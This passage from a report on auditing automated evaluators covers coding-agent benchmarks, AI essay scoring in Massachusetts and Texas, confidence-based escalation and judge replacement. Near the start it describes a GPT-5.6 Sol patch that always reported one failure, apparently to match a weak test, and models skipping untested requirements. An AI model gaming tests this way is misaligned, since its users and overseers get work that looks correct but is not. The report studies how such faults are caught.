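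Others are more debatable. A task from Open Library, an online book catalogue, asked for a count of the notes that a program had failed to move. The official test had only one such note, and GPT-5.6 Sol's patch always reported one failure, however many there were. This looks like cheating, although the example in the task description did use the phrase "one failure". *TestJack* makes no claim about whether the model meant to cheat. It bases its verdict on two other faults, one of which is that the patch left behind notes it could have moved.

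### Reusing each test on every attempt

Auditing every attempt in full takes a lot of work, so there is also a version that requires less. An agent first writes tests for any requirements that the official tests miss, without looking at any attempts. The system then picks a surviving attempt at random, audits it in full, and runs any new tests on all the other surviving attempts at the same task. It does this up to three times per task.

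In one task, agents had to add a cookie store to a Python web library, and 42 attempts passed the official tests. Tests written from the task description alone showed that 11 of these were wrong. Audits of three of the remaining 31 led to four more tests, and 13 attempts failed at least one of them. One of these tests came from a patch that sent secure cookies over encrypted web sockets, although the description allowed them only over HTTPS.

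The cheaper version ran on three of the five benchmarks (DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon), where it found 72.4% of the full audit's refutations at 15.4% of the cost. Writing tests without looking at any attempts found 13.4%, and SWE-ABS, which also strengthens tests in advance, found 9.9%. Most of the faults seem hard to predict without seeing a patch, although this comparison favours the new system because its own full audit is the standard.

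But the cheaper version also refuted about 950 attempts that the full audit had let through. In total it refuted 1,863 attempts, or 64% of those that had passed, compared with the full audit's 43%. *TestJack* attributes most of the disagreement to unclear task descriptions. Whatever its cause, the disagreement casts doubt on the main result, because a test good enough to refute one attempt should be good enough to refute any other that fails it. Either the shared tests were valid and the full audit missed hundreds of faulty patches, or many of them were invalid, in which case the reviewer agent approves bad tests and some of the 1,545 refutations probably rest on bad tests too.

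### How far to trust an auditor made of language models

People could check whether the verdicts are correct by reviewing a sample, but *TestJack* reports no human check of the 1,545 refutations. The reviewer is a language model, and the 72.4% figure measures agreement with the system's own full audit. The final check is therefore a model's reading of the task description.

Part of each verdict doesn't depend on a model's opinion, because anyone can rerun the test and see that the reference solution passes and the patch fails. The uncertain part is whether the description requires the behaviour being tested. This can be hard for people to decide too, as Wang and colleagues found when they inspected patches by hand.

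The main finding would hold even if half of the refutations were wrong, since the success rate would still fall from 50.6% to about 42%. A human check of 200 randomly chosen refutations would give a much better estimate of the true figure. For example, if the reviewers upheld 160 of them, the corrected success rate would be 37%, give or take a point.

The system also assumes that the official tests check only what the description requires, and that the reference solution does everything the description requires. This excludes two kinds of fault:

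- If the official tests require something the description doesn't mention, they reject correct patches. OpenAI's audits found many such tasks, but this system examines only patches that passed, so it can't restore the ones that failed unfairly. The 33.2% may therefore be too low as an estimate of how often the agents succeeded.
- If the reference solution doesn't meet one of the requirements, a valid test of that requirement will fail on it, and the system will discard the test. Patches with the same fault will then escape.

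The method also can't be used at all where no reference solution exists.

The system has a separate rule for unclear task descriptions. If a description states a requirement outright, the system refutes every patch that fails the test for it. If the requirement is only implied, the system counts how many models in the study skipped it. A model counts as having skipped it if most of the model's passing patches fail the test. When more than half of the models skipped the requirement, the system classifies the description as unclear and doesn't refute any patch for failing that test. By this rule, 29 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks had unclear descriptions.

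In one of those tasks, a program that displays a scrolling log needed a flag to show whether it was "following the end". The flag could mean only that the display was at the end, or that it would also scroll automatically. The reference solution used the second meaning, and all 30 audited patches used the first. Refuting them would have been unfair, and one more sentence in the task description would have made the intended meaning clear.

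The rule works well in that case, but it treats a mistake that most models share as a fault in the description. Models often make the same mistakes, and *TestJack* acknowledges that they may skip a requirement they understood because training rarely rewards behaviour that nobody tests. The rule can also be too harsh. If half of the models correctly guess what an ambiguous description meant, the system refutes the patches of those that guessed differently.

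These results also affect how to read SWEPatchTest, which took 110 of its 619 tasks from DeepSWE and 342 from SWE-bench Pro. SWEPatchTest counts a patch as correct if it passes the official tests. Lu and colleagues screened the tasks for weak tests but removed only three of DeepSWE's 113. If even half of the refutations on DeepSWE are right, about a fifth of the passing patches there are faulty, and a suite should reject them. GPT-5.6 Sol's suites accepted only 34% of the DeepSWE patches counted as correct, compared with 79% on tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual. Some of the rejections counted as errors may have been right.

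## Finding faults in an evaluator already in use

Tests with known answers catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for. Once an evaluator is in use, people can find other faults by reviewing some of its decisions. They can rarely review more than a small fraction, so what they learn depends on how they choose which decisions to review.

### Choosing cases to review

Suppose an agency uses an automated evaluator to decide 100,000 benefit claims a month, and staff can review 1,000 of them. If they pick the 1,000 at random and find 50 mistakes, the evaluator's error rate is about 5%, give or take 1.4 points.

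A random sample contains few cases from any small group. If 1% of claimants are self-employed, a sample of 1,000 will include about ten of them. If the evaluator were wrong about 30% of self-employed claimants, staff would see only about three of those mistakes among nearly 50 others.

A stratified sample fixes the number of people from each group in advance, for example 200 self-employed claimants and 800 others. If staff find 60 mistakes among the self-employed and 40 among the others, the error rates are 30% and 5%. To get the overall rate, the agency has to weight each group's rate by its true share of claimants. If 1% of claimants are self-employed, the overall rate is 0.01 × 30% + 0.99 × 5%, or 5.25%. Dividing all 100 mistakes by 1,000 reviews would give 10%, which is too high because self-employed people make up a fifth of the sample.

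A few cases from a small group reveal little about an evaluator's errors, as one check on essay marking shows. The Rhode Island Department of Education's *2025 RICAS Technical Report* (2026) describes the scoring engine for the state's school tests, a program trained to predict human graders' marks. Before using it, the scoring company compared its marks with human ones on about 290 essays for each question. The company also compared the average engine and human marks for any group of students with at least ten essays, and flagged a gap of 0.125 standard deviations or more if it was statistically significant. But at this engine's typical level of agreement with human graders, a gap of that size would be significant only about half the time even with 75 essays. With ten essays, the gap would have to be about three times as large.

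Staff can also target cases that look suspicious, such as those with complaints, very low scores or a new kind of claim. This finds faults quickly but can't give an overall error rate. If 40 of 100 disputed decisions are wrong, those might be the only mistakes among the 100,000, or there might be thousands more that nobody disputed. An agency can combine these methods as long as it records why staff reviewed each case and leaves out the targeted cases when it estimates the error rate.

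### How many cases a rare fault takes

If a fault affects a share f of decisions, the chance that n random cases all miss it is (1−f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the number needed for a 95% chance of including at least one faulty case:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1−f) ≈ 3/f

| Share of decisions affected | Random cases needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.19% | about 1,600 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 |

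The reviewer also has to recognise the fault. If an essay's mark is two points too low, a reviewer may put it down to ordinary disagreement between graders. If reviewers recognise only half of the faulty cases, the sample needed doubles from 1,600 to 3,200. Even a mistake they recognise may look like a one-off. Five cases might be enough to show a pattern, but a 95% chance of including at least five requires a sample of about 4,900.

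### The Massachusetts essays

In 2025, about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in the Massachusetts state tests, or 0.19%, got the wrong score. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, a Boston.com news report, describes how the fault was found. The state sends schools preliminary results so that they can report problems. In mid-July, an elementary school teacher in Lowell noticed that some scores didn't match the students' essays. The district's assistant superintendent, Wendy Crocker-Roberge, regraded three of them. One was off by one point, another by two, and the third had received zero out of seven when she thought it deserved six.

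The state's education department blamed a temporary technical issue, which it said it had resolved by early August, and its contractor had the affected essays rescored. The department said the problem affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts. That is hard to reconcile with 1,400 essays, which would be nearly ten per district.

People were already reading some of the essays the engine scored. According to Massachusetts DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, the engine gives the first score in grades 3 to 8, and trained people also score 10% of the responses. A random 10% of all the essays would have included about 140 of those with faulty scores, and the chance of including none would have been practically zero.

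The 10% of essays that people scored may not have been a random sample. Rhode Island uses the same tests as Massachusetts in grades 3 to 8, and the two states' answers are scored together in one pool. The Rhode Island Department of Education's published routing rules sent an ordinary essay to a person only if the engine's confidence in its score was among the lowest 10%. Nobody would have read an essay that the engine scored wrongly but with high confidence. According to the Rhode Island report, this design "yields no paired human–machine scores", so human and machine scores could not be compared. Massachusetts, however, told Boston.com that people scored the 10% to compare scores and look for discrepancies.

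If Rhode Island's account also applies to Massachusetts, the routine check probably missed the fault because the wrong scores came with high confidence. This is an inference, because Massachusetts hasn't said what the technical issue was or why the check missed it. Another possibility, suggested by the routing rules, is that some essays' text fields arrived empty. When the engine timed out or met certain other errors, it sent the essay to a person, but when the text field was empty, the system marked the essay "blank" and no person saw it. This could explain a zero for a good essay, but not the scores that were off by one or two points.

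Summary statistics would have done little to reveal the fault. Even if every faulty essay had lost six points, the average over all 750,000 would have fallen by only about 0.01. An unusual number of zeros might have stood out in a single batch if the fault affected many essays scored around the same time.

The scoring company checked its human graders by secretly mixing essays with known scores into each grader's work, at a rate of 5%. The same check might have worked on the engine. Sending such essays through the engine every few minutes would reveal a temporary fault that affected everything scored at that time, but it could still miss a fault that depended on something unusual in the essay.

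In grade 10, the engine and a person both score every Massachusetts essay, so a zero for a good essay should produce a large disagreement between the two scores. Crocker-Roberge suggested that one human check for every ten essays may not yet be enough for tests with serious consequences. But if those checks go to the engine's lowest-confidence scores, changing how the state selects essays could matter more than checking more of them.

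### Requests for rescoring in Texas

Texas schools and parents can ask for a person to rescore a written answer. Menchaca reports that requests on the state reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. In 2026 the state raised more than 13,300 reading scores as a result. A computer had first scored 58% of those answers, and people had first scored the rest.

Human scores were roughly twice as likely to go up as the computer's. The computer alone scores about three-quarters of the answers but accounted for only 58% of the increases, so the 58% doesn't show that it makes more mistakes than people do.

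That doesn't show that people are less accurate either. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* explains that the state sends people the answers that its engine flags as unusual or scores with the least confidence, so they get many of the hardest ones. And districts, which know their students, choose which answers to submit.

According to News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), a review costs $50, but a district pays only if the score stays the same. This encourages districts to choose carefully which tests to submit. In 2025, nearly three in ten requests had led to a higher score by late July. In 2026, with three times as many requests, about two in ten did. The drop is consistent with districts submitting their strongest cases first and then moving on to weaker ones, though it could have other causes.

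A review also can't lower a score, so some scores will go up even if the first grader was as good as the second. Suppose two equally good graders disagree on 40% of essays, and each gives the higher score in half of those cases. Rescoring a random set of essays would raise 20% of the scores. The 21% in Texas is therefore weak evidence of a fault in the engine.

The state's defence has a similar problem. Its officials emphasize how few scores change, and San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026) puts the figure at less than 0.5% of all written answers on the reading tests. But nobody rescored the answers that schools didn't submit. More than 3.2 million students took the tests. If each request covered one student's test and only the scores that were raised had been too low, about 0.4% of students were affected. If the other tests were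 as likely to go up as the submitted ones, about 660,000 students were affected, or roughly a fifth. The true number is probably between these two estimates, but it can't be determined from the rescoring requests.

The state also argues that scoring everything by hand would take four to five times as many graders, cost another $15 million to $20 million a year, and delay the results. An official wrote to one superintendent that the discrepancies affect human and computer scores alike and reflect the difficulty of grading writing.

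A court accepted much of this in July 2025, when it ruled against a group of districts that had sued over the tests. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that rescoring can show whether the computer and a person agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'". That is true of a single essay with two scores, but a pattern across many essays can still show where to look for faults. Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring in 2025. Scores rose on 85% of them, and in nearly 40% of cases the increase was four points or more on a ten-point scale. Statewide, scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts submitted, compared with 28% for all grades.

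These might still be extreme cases of ordinary disagreement, if districts picked the worst few from thousands of tests. The state could find out by taking a random sample of third-grade essays and having two people grade each one without seeing the original score.

Texas already has a sample of this kind. In spring 2024, people scored a random 10% of the answers without seeing the engine's scores, and the Texas Education Agency reports that the engine met all the agency's standards on each question. This is much better evidence about the engine's overall accuracy than the rescoring requests. But the standards are based on averages and overall agreement, so the engine could meet them despite a fault as rare as the one in Massachusetts.

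Relying on requests also leaves out people who don't know they can complain or can't afford to. Ben Jones, the principal of a Dallas high school where most families have low incomes, told reporters that parents there were unlikely to risk $50. The district paid instead and submitted 59 of the school's tests. Scores went up on 22 of them, and seven students who had failed their English test passed.

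### Sending uncertain cases to people

If an evaluator knows when it is likely to be wrong, people can concentrate on those cases. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a way to do this with a guarantee. Their judges decide which of two answers people would prefer:

1. A cheap judge gives a verdict and a confidence score. If the confidence is above a threshold, the verdict stands.
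2. Otherwise a stronger judge tries, with its own threshold.
3. If no judge is confident enough, the system gives no verdict, and a person can decide.

To set a threshold, the program starts with a very strict one and tests it on a calibration set, usually 500 pairs with human preferences. It then lowers the threshold step by step as long as disagreement with people is fairly certain to stay below a limit, such as 15%. For example, 300 of the 500 verdicts might pass a threshold, with 30 of them (10%) disagreeing with people. Allowing for chance, the true disagreement rate is unlikely to be above about 13%, so the program can try a lower threshold.

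The calibration set is needed because judges are overconfident. Jung and colleagues tried accepting GPT-4's verdicts whenever it gave them a probability of at least 85%. On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, this accepted 95% of the verdicts but reached the target of 85% agreement with people in only one of 1,000 trials. With calibrated thresholds, the system accepted 63% of the verdicts and reached the target in 91% of trials. Results also improved when they measured confidence by prompting each judge up to five times, with different examples of human preferences each time, and averaging the probabilities.

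The cases the system left undecided were also harder for people. On average, 82% of annotators agreed with the majority on those pairs, compared with 90% on the pairs it decided. In Texas, too, the engine did poorly on the answers it was least confident about. Escalation therefore sends people many of the cases where they help most.

A calibrated confidence threshold doesn't find errors that a judge makes with confidence. The guarantee covers average agreement with people across all accepted verdicts, not agreement on each kind of work. If the system accepts 6,320 of 10,000 verdicts and 85% of them agree with people, the other 948 don't, and all of those could involve the same kind of answer. A fault that affects 0.19% of cases would appear about once in a calibration set of 500, too rarely to have much effect on the threshold. Stronger judges can't correct these errors because the system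 never sends them the cases.

An agency that uses escalation therefore also needs to review a random sample of confident verdicts. If its staff can review 1,000 cases a week, they could review the 600 least confident verdicts and a random 400 of the rest. After four weeks they would have reviewed 1,600 confident verdicts, enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a fault that affects 0.19% of such verdicts.

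### Replacing the evaluator

Replacing a judge with a newer or larger model might reduce its errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) tested two series of upgrades on four sets of work that people had already judged. One series was four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and the other was four successive releases of MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7.

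Only the step from the smallest Qwen3 to the next size clearly improved accuracy, and only on two of the sets. On LLMBar, which uses deliberately misleading answers, accuracy rose from 46% to 62%. On another set, PandaLM, the largest Qwen3 was slightly less accurate than the smallest, at 77% against 78%. No step between MiniMax releases changed accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points, and none of those changes was statistically significant.

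More accurate judges were generally less affected by the order of the answers, but the bias didn't disappear. Swapping the two answers changed 32% of the smallest Qwen3's verdicts on LLMBar, compared with 12% to 15% for the MiniMax releases. The newest release, M2.7, was at the top of that range (14.7%). These results cover only two families of models, so other upgrades may do better.

A new judge can make different mistakes from the old one even if its accuracy is the same. Suppose each is right on 850 of 1,000 cases, but they give different verdicts on 140. The new judge corrects 70 of the old one's mistakes and makes 70 new ones. Some people who used to get correct decisions would now get wrong ones, and the overall accuracy wouldn't show it.

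Comparing the judges on the same cases also reduces the labeling needed. If the verdict is either accept or reject, exactly one judge is right whenever they disagree, so people need to label only the 140 changed verdicts to find out which judge is more accurate. If the new judge were right on 90 of them and the old one on 50, the new one would be four percentage points more accurate, with a standard error of about 1.2 points. People would still need to check a random sample of the unchanged verdicts to find mistakes that both judges make.

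The audit also has to cover confidence thresholds and any correction based on the old judge's error rates, because these may not suit the new judge. ACT (2026), which runs a college admission test in the United States, repeated its validation studies when it replaced its essay-scoring engine. It had about 14,000 human-scored essays for training and checking the new one. Texas effectively changes its engine during every test. It retrains the engine on that year's human scores, checks it on essays it held back, and rescores all the answers.

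A judge that hasn't changed still needs new audits, because its error rates can change with each new release of the agent it judges (*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, 2026).

### Finding and reversing the affected decisions

When someone finds a faulty decision, the organisation has to work out which other decisions the same fault affected. This is much easier if it has kept the right records from the start.

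| Record for each decision | How it helps |
|---|---|
| The work exactly as the evaluator received it | Staff can run a corrected evaluator on it, or see that the text arrived blank |
| Version of the model, prompt, rules and settings | Staff can find everything that a faulty version decided |
| Time and batch | Staff can find decisions made during a temporary fault |
| Raw reply and the verdict that the program read from it | Staff can tell a wrong verdict from a misread one |
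| Confidence, and whether a person reviewed the case | Staff can see which cases nobody checked |
| Later decisions that used the verdict | Staff can correct ratings, places or payments |

An experiment by Yang and colleagues shows why the raw reply matters. They had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, and accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points between the first round and the end. But when their program couldn't read a judge's first-round reply, it recorded a vote for answer A and didn't track how often this happened. The improvement may have come from the debate or from the program reading later replies more successfully, and the researchers couldn't tell which without rerunning the experiment.

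With good records, staff can trace a fault in a few steps:

1. Describe the fault as a condition they can search for, such as every essay that the engine scored on a particular afternoon.
2. Check a random sample of cases just outside that condition. If 300 cases contain no sign of the fault, it probably affects fewer than 1% of the cases there. If some do contain it, the condition is too narrow.
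3. Decide all the matching cases again, using people or a corrected evaluator that has passed its own audit.
4. Correct everything that depended on the old verdicts, and tell the people affected.

The scoring company in Rhode Island already did much of this for its human graders. If a grader's accuracy slipped, the company could cancel all the scores that person had given during the affected period and send the essays to other graders. An organisation can treat a faulty version of an evaluator the same way. It should decide in advance whether corrections can lower scores, which Texas doesn't allow.

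Correcting decisions based on faulty verdicts can take more work than correcting the verdicts. Menchaca reported that Texas had to recalculate school ratings after its experts gave credit for more typed answers. If the verdicts were used as rewards to train an AI model, correcting them in the records won't change what the model learned. The developer would have to retrain the model from a copy saved before the fault.

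Without records, the people affected have to do the work, as when Robodebt recipients had to look for old payslips. Some effects are hard to undo even with good records. According to the News-Journal article, students in Texas can spend weeks after the school year ends believing they have failed, and may have to plan for a remedial class or give up a sport. The seven students in Dallas whose failing scores became passes got their new results that summer. If the fault had taken another few months to find, they could already have taken a remedial class or missed a season of their sport.
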